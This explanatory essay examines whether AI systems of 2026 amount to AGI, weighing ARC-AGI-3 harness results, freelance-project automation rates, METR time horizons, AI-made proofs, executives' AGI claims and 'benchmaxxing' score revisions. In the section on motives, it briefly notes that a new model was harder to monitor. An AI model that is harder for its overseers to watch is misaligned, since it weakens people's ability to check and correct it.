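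The higher number seems more informative about whether these systems can learn something unfamiliar, because the human testers could also remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The lower number is better for comparing models. The choice changes which model is ahead, since Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness and loses to it with the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, when the comparable figure for Astra was 62.7%. That is still an eightfold increase in two months.

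### How Astra played

Astra used its shorthand, which Marcus welcomed as a symbolic world model, to record plans as well as the state of a game. In one game with movable parts, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", meaning that it should lengthen the part with color 8 to three units and then shorten the part with color 10 to two. It also listed the coordinates of the control for each operation. In a different game, it recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and the fact that the player was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen other models take notes like these, but Astra's were more precise and packed in more information.

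When ARC Prize also let Astra run code, it wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would move. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what appeared on the screen. Floridi and colleagues said a language model couldn't do this sort of checking alone. Astra did it with a code interpreter, which the human testers didn't have.

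When its reasoning was preserved but it could not run code, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it could win. Instead, models tend either to miss a game's rules or to work them out and then use about as few actions as a person.

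Efficiency can be measured in money as well as in actions. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas the testers earned roughly $13 for each game they tried. Astra therefore learns from less experience than people do but at a much higher cost, although prices for a given level of AI performance have usually fallen fast.

### Learning or preparation?

The hidden games were designed to differ from the public ones. The foundation considered two games too similar if a program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate programs. So Astra can't have won by remembering solutions unless the hidden games leaked.

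A company could still have prepared a model for games like these. Suppose OpenAI had generated thousands of them and trained Astra on the attempts that succeeded. Astra would have learned to try every key, look for a picture that might be the target, and check whether the last level's rules still apply. It would still have to discover how the paint works in cd82, so it would really be learning in each game. But the habits might not help much with a problem that doesn't look like a game on a grid. Chollet expected companies to try this with ARC-AGI-3 too, though at greater expense, and ARC Prize's analysis leaves open whether OpenAI did.

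Results on other tasks are the best available evidence, and they are mixed. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, working in a coding harness, beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial game released after its training data ended. The model may have known the first *Slay the Spire*, but it had to deal with new material on a screen quite unlike ARC's. But TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on a broad index of AI ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. If Astra had become eight times better at learning in general, one would expect a higher score. The index may depend more on knowledge and practiced skills than on learning, but that would probably explain only part of the discrepancy.

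The most reasonable reading is that Astra learns unfamiliar rules from a few moves, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows how far this ability extends. Learning this way is more than many critics expected of a language model in 2025. It could be a broad ability that showed up in the games, or one that OpenAI trained specifically for tasks with clear rules and quick feedback. Disclosing the training data or testing Astra in a completely different format would help determine which.

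Before any model did well, the benchmark's makers said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. They repeated this when OpenAI used Astra's result to support its talk of an "AGI era", because the games cover only a small and tidy part of what people deal with. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has an ending that a designer chose. A manager whose best employee has just resigned can't undo her response, and may not know for months whether she handled it well. ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to find a goal that has already been set, so it doesn't test whether a system can decide what is worth doing.

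Chollet proposed a different sign of AGI in December 2024, writing that it will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether a system can create new ideas rather than apply known ones. Most people also find it hard to create new ideas. If ordinary testers struggle with the new tasks too, a low AI score will not be evidence of the gap Chollet described.

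## How much human work can they do?

OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, so results from real jobs are better evidence of how close these systems are to meeting its definition than scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system learns a small game.

### Paid freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as 240 self-contained freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis, game development and video animation. The projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. They took professionals more than 6,000 hours, so the average project took at least 25 hours and cost about $600.

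An agent has to complete each project from start to finish. Human evaluators then compare its work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators rate the agent's work at least as good.

| System | Date | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
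| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 21% | about 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The first four figures appear in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5. Anthropic reported the others when it announced Fable 5.2. Some of the increase came from the stronger supporting software that the Center gave the newer models. Even so, a rise from 6 projects to 99 in thirteen months is strong evidence that these systems are a step toward AGI in the first sense, which is being closer on some measure. It gives little indication of whether AGI will use the same design.

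The index's makers found that evaluators most often rejected the early agents' work for poor quality, such as a drawing made of crude shapes or a robotic voice-over. Many other deliverables were incomplete, like a video that lasted seconds instead of minutes. Some files wouldn't open, and others were inconsistent, such as 3D views that showed the same house differently. The early agents succeeded mostly at audio editing, simple images, writing and data collection. Fable 5.2 still fails 141 projects. A large share of these are probably visual work, such as architecture and animation, because agents have no automatic check for problems like a staircase that looks wrong.

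The index also leaves out a lot of work. Every project is self-contained, so no agent has to calm an angry client, train a colleague or notice that the client has ordered the wrong thing. A system could score 100% and still not outperform people at most economically valuable work.

### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of tasks. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an agent and fits a curve to the results:

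P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time an expert needs for the task, and *b* controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a probability of 50%, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter, and is the task length at which the probability is 80%. The table gives METR's estimates for three models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes the estimates for GPT-5, which come from an earlier version of the task collection.

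| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

Opus 4.6 succeeded only half the time on tasks that take an expert nearly two working days. For it to succeed 80% of the time, the tasks had to be about one-fourteenth as long. Many employers would want a success rate above 80%. GPT-5's two figures imply a *b* of about 0.8, and the same curve gives a task length of only half a minute at 99%. That figure is a rough extrapolation, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Still, it suggests why a system with an impressive horizon may be unsuitable for running a payroll.

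METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work. Agents usually finish much faster than people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* confuses the two when it says METR found that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. METR also warns that an agent doesn't have an even chance at every task as long as its horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

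The human times also come from people new to the project, and an employee who knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task in 20 minutes. METR's tasks are better defined than most paid work, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. When people judged the agents' output as a whole instead, performance dropped substantially.

Estimates of long time horizons are very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) estimates Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR, where Cotra works, had just corrected a statistical mistake. The interval is wide partly because only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

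The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recent estimates are closer to four months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. But some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reports that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If so, horizons exaggerated progress while models were moving through that easier range, mostly in 2023 and 2024, and the same multiple now represents more improvement than it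 did then.

In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It found continued exponential growth on some abilities but weaker results on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When the models had to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of their designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Time horizons therefore support the first meaning of "a step" for software and similar work, but not for jobs that consist mainly of judgment.

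### A general index and an office test

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can compare models released years apart and tested in different ways. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Progress sped up after the first models trained to reason appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI reports that the best score then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

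However, a point on this index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which score highest on its index. Epoch is one small employer with demanding work, and a near miss would count as a failure. But the people who set the tasks knew exactly what a good result looked like, which is rarely true of a benchmark.

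### Proofs

Mathematics is the field where AI has most clearly done work that experts could not do before. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. In October 2026 AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that allows much larger errors. Human experts have since worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

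On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines and that two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the day after the announcement. Alpöge says that he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

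Nobody can yet read the proof in the ordinary sense. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. This doesn't make the result less certain, but mathematicians also want to know why it is true, partly because the reason may help with other problems, and nobody has worked that out yet.

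OpenAI's results are better evidence of what a model can do with little guidance. On October 6, 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. A mathematician with that success rate could still have a brilliant career if she could tell which of her answers were right. The Xena Project found that about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check, so somebody has to read the arguments in the rest to check them.

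AI's mathematical proofs show that it has moved closer to human ability, and in places beyond it, on one kind of intellectual work. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) mentions that some people see the Riemann proof as the beginning of superintelligence, but that goes too far, because a system can be extraordinary at proofs and still draw a house that changes shape. The proofs also support the third meaning of "a step", in which these systems bring AGI nearer by helping with research, though only to the extent that better mathematics leads to better AI.

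### How much of AI research does AI do?

More direct evidence for the third meaning comes from AI companies. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision (Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The February figure was below 1%. Anthropic based the estimate on its own models' ratings of how far Claude, rather than a person, had led the work.

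This method has an obvious weakness, since Claude models judged Claude's contribution. The share is also hard to interpret even if every rating is correct. Suppose a laboratory has 100 projects, all led by people, and then lets Claude run 35 cheap experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. Claude now leads 35 of 135 projects, or 26%, although people still lead 100. The estimate is better evidence of a rapid change since February than of how much human work Claude has replaced.

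OpenAI makes a similar claim. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the company reported in November that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Agents with that record would be useful, but someone would have to check all their work.

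The share of work AI does is a separate measure from how much it speeds the work up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which people spent eight hours making a training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had AI, so the gain over working without it may be larger. But a single well-defined task suits AI better than most research does.

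METR has also examined progress at Anthropic as a whole. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this conclusion properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

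Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for computers, even infinitely fast researchers could only double its speed. Anthropic once estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that making researchers' labor about five times faster would be enough. Because these estimates differ so widely, it is risky to infer a particular date for AGI from "Claude leads a quarter of the work".

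Full automation still looked some way off in mid-2026. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 that June and judged that it probably could not fully and reliably carry out frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, but in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. These are failures of judgment, like the useless test designs described in METR's November update.

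### Use in ordinary businesses

Outside the AI industry, the effects are much smaller. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter, 16% of employees said they used AI at work every day. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, the same share as before. In his November essay *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

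These figures are crude. A business counts as a user whether one employee has tried a chatbot or agents handle all its invoices. McKinsey's share could also stay flat while the effect at each of those companies grew. Moderate use would hardly show in national statistics either. If 16% of workers each save half an hour in an eight-hour day, output per hour rises by about 1%, and a rise that small, spread over three years, is hard to separate from everything else that affects productivity.

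### Why the effects are small so far

One explanation is that benchmarks overstate how useful these systems are. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the companies' internal data on time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) with horizons that others have projected from the Epoch index and METR's results. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

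Some of that gap comes from how task length is measured, because an hour's work for an OpenAI researcher who knows the project may take METR's outside contractors most of a day. The projections also weren't METR's own. But the comparison is still useful, because slow adoption can't explain results from inside OpenAI, where staff know the models well, have access to the best ones and have strong reasons to use them. When agents fail at more than half of the staff's two-to-four-hour tasks, the most likely reason is the agents' limitations.

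The other explanation is that the systems have improved faster than companies have adopted them. The Remote Labor Index supports this, because it tests systems on real paid projects, and the best score roughly doubled between September and November. Few companies can test a new model, change their procedures and train their staff in two months. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, partly because owners had to rearrange the buildings first.

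Both explanations seem partly right, and the cost of checking connects them. Suppose a firm normally pays a freelancer $600 for a project. An agent's attempt costs $20, and an expert charges $150 to check it. If the work isn't good enough, the firm hires the freelancer after all:

expected cost = $20 + $150 + (1 − success rate) × $600

At Fable 5's success rate of about 16%, the project costs $674 on average, so the firm loses money by trying the agent first. At Fable 5.2's 41% it costs $524, a saving of 13%, and at 80% it would cost $290. The firm breaks even at 28%. With these invented but reasonable prices, a firm that ignored agents in June was right to do so, and McKinsey's August survey would have found no effect on its profits. Ignoring them in December would be a mistake, unless the firm's projects are of a kind that agents still get wrong.

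## What does a company's announcement of AGI establish?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Two months later, OpenAI reported how often its agents failed at research tasks. Whether that report conflicts with Brockman's statement depends on what he meant, and he said several different things on the day of the launch. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a blunter claim about the same model.

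### What the executives said

None of the statements below reports a measurement.

| When (2026) | Speaker | Words | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Huang | "I think we've achieved AGI" | Personal judgment, which he later qualified |
| Days before the launch | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "irrelevant marketing term" | Opinion about the word "AGI" |
| September 3 | Brockman | "For me personally, I do think we're there" | Personal judgment |
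| September 3 | Brockman | "I think it might be about this model" | Guess about when people will later say AGI began |
| September 3 | Brockman | "Welcome to the AGI era" | Slogan |
| September 6 | Huang | "AGI has arrived" | Flat assertion |

Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Brockman made his guess while imagining people looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI was created. Nobody can check that guess in 2026, and the answer will depend partly on how people use the term "AGI" by then. His judgment deserves some weight because he has seen models that outsiders haven't, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide for themselves. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, adds that he thought it "reasonable" to call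 Astra the first AGI.

He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it, so he wasn't relying on a test that only Astra passed. NDTV notes that OpenAI didn't formally declare AGI in its official documents on the model. Some headlines omitted these hedges, including The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

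Altman had already called AGI "a very sloppy term" in January 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. When he introduced GPT-5 that August, he described it as "generally intelligent" but said he thought an AGI should keep learning after release (The Star, *OpenAI releases ChatGPT-5 as AI race accelerates*, 2025). Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system keeps its memories in its parameters or in written notes is a detail, as long as it can learn and adapt. Astra could therefore count as AGI for Brockman but not for Altman, if Altman meant lasting changes to the model itself.

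Huang's post didn't define AGI. He congratulated OpenAI, mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips it had used to train Astra, and said 400,000 more were "coming online next", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Field's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'I think we've achieved AGI'* reports that he made his March claim on Lex Fridman's podcast. According to a summary of that report, he had in mind agents that could run a successful business, but later said they were nowhere near running a company over the long term. Either AGI had already arrived in March and Astra didn't bring it in September, or Huang's March claim was premature.

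### What outsiders found

On September 10 the AGI Society, which has a conference and journal on AGI, compared Astra with tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since 1950. It found no direct results for Astra on many of the abilities these tests cover. For Turing's imitation game, it found evidence only from earlier GPT models, and GPT-4.5's success had depended heavily on the persona in its instructions. The Wozniak coffee test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which Astra couldn't attempt without a robot.

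AGI Society also warned against giving Astra credit for other models' work. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had only put it into a form a computer could check. A company may have one system that proves theorems and another that handles spreadsheets, but the usual definitions of AGI require a single system to do both.

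Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone with access to Astra can test this prediction. It is also a demanding standard, since one odd failure would disqualify a system that did almost everything else well. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. If she is right, neither Brockman nor his critics can show whether Astra is AGI.

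Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped develop the definition based on ten human abilities but then judged Astra by the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. Some of those tasks are too demanding, since one requires discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, which hardly any person makes. But Marcus didn't move the goalposts by using them, because he made the bet at the end of 2024, almost a year before the ten-ability definition appeared. Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality, and as far as Marcus knew in September, no AI had managed any of them (quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum thread).

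### Scores that changed after the launch

OpenAI's announcement rested on a table of test results, some of which changed that afternoon. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) was 4.2% in the first five copies, but that number and four others were different in a copy from 5:20 p.m. TNW reports that the hallucination rate dropped to 2% and later went back to 4.2%, and that the score of Claude Fable 5.1, a rival model from Anthropic, on a set of hard mathematics problems went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

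OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. That may explain the change in the hallucination rate, depending on how many questions the test had. With 100 questions, errors would fall from about four to two, which could easily be chance, but with 5,000 they would fall from 210 to 100, which would be hard to attribute to chance. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy looked for the number of questions in OpenAI's technical documentation and didn't find it. Fable 5.1's score fell by almost ten points, which is more than the variation OpenAI described.

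Reuel and Hardy call the practice "benchmaxxing", meaning that a company reruns a test under different conditions until the result improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI offers a more ordinary explanation, that scores often change in the last hours before a launch while engineers are still settling on a version. He suggests that companies say what they changed whenever they revise a published figure. TNW found that most of the revisions favored OpenAI, but two of Anthropic's scores went up. The difference between Astra inventing things 2% and 4.2% of the time should not change anyone's opinion on whether it is AGI. The revisions matter more for comparisons between companies, where a few points can change which model looks best.

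### What each side stands to gain

For years OpenAI had an unusual financial reason to declare AGI. When Microsoft began investing in the company in 2019, the two agreed that Microsoft's license would cover only pre-AGI technology and that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) explained that a declaration would have restricted Microsoft's access to future technology after Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion. The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies also defined AGI financially, as a system able to earn about $100 billion in profits, which is an odd measure of intelligence but one that accountants could have checked.

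Microsoft pushed to remove the clause and reportedly considered walking away from the deal. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if AGI came first. In April 2026 they revised the agreement again so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress. Brockman could therefore tell reporters at the Astra launch that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger but a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a passage from The New Stack that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

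This change removed one reason to distrust Brockman when he announced an era in September 2026, since the announcement took nothing away from Microsoft. But it also meant that nobody had to verify his claim. A panel would have needed a definition and evidence, and Microsoft would have had a strong interest in finding mistakes.

OpenAI still has other reasons to talk about AGI. The idea helped it raise billions of dollars, and the Financial Times linked Astra's timing to a planned stock-market listing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Investors might pay more for the first company to build AGI than for one of several companies selling similar assistants, especially when Chinese competitors charge less. Huang's post didn't excite them much, though, and *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) set out to explain why. The claim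 also carries a risk. OpenAI admitted at the launch that Astra was harder to monitor, and a government that believed the company had built AGI would have more reason to regulate it.

Nvidia profits from OpenAI both as a chip supplier and as an investor, having put $30 billion into the company in February. Huang was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had just called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's data center there and was raising about $3 billion at the time. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

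Doubters have interests too. Marcus is well known largely because he criticizes language models, and he has a bet to win. ARC Prize is preparing another test of the gap between AI and AGI, which would attract less interest if everyone agreed that AGI had arrived. Forrester sells advice to businesses, which have good reason to buy it if AGI is here but "just barely competent". Companies can also influence which opinions appear first. Marcus complained that enthusiasts got an early look at Astra while sceptics did not, which may explain some of the praise on launch day.

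### Why a motive doesn't refute a claim

TechSpot (2026) wrote that Huang sounded as if he was "just trying to sell more Nvidia chips". Even if he was, AGI might still have arrived. But that motive would make him more likely to claim it had arrived when it hadn't, so his claim would be weaker evidence.

Suppose a reader has chosen a definition of AGI and thinks there is a 20% chance that Astra meets it. She guesses that Huang would announce AGI with a probability of 90% if Astra met her definition, and 80% if it didn't, because he has chips to sell either way. After reading his post, she should estimate the chance as:

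(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22%

A company's announcement of AGI is almost no evidence for its claim, but it doesn't make AGI any less likely. Readers would be mistaken to lower their estimate because they dislike the company.

A statement is better evidence when the speaker had little reason to make it unless it was true. ARC Prize had predicted that AI would need more moves than people to solve its games, and then reported that Astra usually needed fewer. OpenAI's admission about monitoring is credible because it makes the product less attractive. An outsider learns more about Astra from either statement than from "AGI has arrived".

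### Four questions for the next announcement

A reader can judge any announcement of this kind by asking:

1. **Definition:** What does the speaker mean by AGI, and did they choose that meaning before they saw the results?
2. **Measure:** Which result bears on that definition, and how do people score on the same tasks?
3. **Conditions:** Which model, harness and settings produced the result, and how many attempts did it take?
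4. **Independent check:** Who outside the company has repeated the test, and what access did they have?

Huang's post fails on the definition of AGI. Brockman's case is less clear, because AGI Society says he didn't define AGI, while The Next Web says he used OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans". Even if he did, the phrase doesn't specify which humans or what the systems are smarter at, as Rebecca Johnson asks.

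OpenAI's charter defines AGI more specifically, in terms of economically valuable work, but the company published no result on its own test of such work for Astra, the model that supposedly opened the AGI era. On a similar test from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored roughly 80 Elo points below its predecessor, according to TNW. That is a small decline, since an 80-point gap in Elo, the rating system used in chess, means that the stronger side wins about 61% of the time.

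The ARC-AGI-3 result is much stronger on test conditions and independent checking, because ARC Prize ran the test itself with both harnesses. Its weakness is that it measures how well a system learns small games, which is only part of general intelligence.

OpenAI's next announcement may be harder to check. In late August, Altman expected the company to have an internal system that could be called AGI by the end of the year, according to *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026). Outsiders could test that system only if OpenAI gave an evaluator such as METR or ARC Prize access to it. The company could instead publish some of the system's best work, such as a correct proof, but that wouldn't show how many other tasks the system had failed.

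## Is there a race or a war over AI?

If OpenAI does have an internal system it can call AGI by the end of 2026, many news outlets will report that it has won the AI race. That claim would be unclear, because people use "race" for at least three contests. Companies compete for users, and some of them also compete to be the first to build AGI. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, compete for economic and military power, which they expect AI to increase.

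A race in the ordinary sense has a finish line, and coming second is much worse than coming first. Car makers have competed for buyers for more than a century without anyone winning, so their rivalry, though fierce, isn't a race. A war requires even more, because the parties must be enemies who set out to harm each other.

### Competing for users

In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", fearing that people would ask a chatbot their questions instead of using a search engine. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. The next day Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, presented a version of its search engine Bing that used an OpenAI model. "The race starts today," said Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. He told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft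 had made Google "dance".

Google and Microsoft had both rushed their chatbots. In an advertisement, Google's Bard credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value on the day Reuters pointed out the error. Microsoft's Bing chatbot sent a New York Times columnist messages declaring love for him and urging him to leave his wife. Microsoft then allowed only shorter conversations.

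Being early brought little lasting advantage. A year later, Bing still handled less than 4% of the world's searches. Google recovered so well that in December 2025, after it released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI. The contest is real, but it has no finish line, because OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users can leave whenever a rival's product is better or cheaper.

### Competing to build AGI first

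Some of these companies also want to reach AGI before anyone else, and their leaders have said so for years. In a 2015 email made public through a lawsuit, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects more recent statements. Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI at superintelligence, Meta created a laboratory to pursue it, and a start-up called Safe Superintelligence plans to make it its only product.

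A lead that rivals can't close would make AI development a true race. Anthropic predicted such a lead in an investor document that TechCrunch reported on in 2023. It expected the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 to be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

So far no company has taken a lasting lead. On ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, the lead passed from Anthropic to OpenAI and back between July and November 2026. Competition continued after Brockman announced the "AGI era", and within ten weeks Anthropic had a model that completed about twice as many Remote Labor Index projects as Astra. Anthropic's prediction concerns what happens after 2026, so it may still come true. But AGI has no agreed definition, and for now each company can decide for itself what counts as reaching it.

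### How governments came to talk of a race

In July 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That September Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would become "the leader in the world". *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites his remark as typical of the growing talk of an AI "arms race". In the United States, the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded to the Chinese plan with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the contest to the space race, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

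Such language was still uncommon in the news. For *RheFrameDetect*, Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021) used 14,072 articles from 2012 to 2019 that mentioned AI, drawn from Reuters, two specialist publications and a large news database. Human annotators found that 942 of them, or about 7%, contained a phrase that presented AI as a competition. They counted broadly, including a sentence about a Chinese company beating Facebook in speech-processing contests as well as talk of a great-power rivalry.

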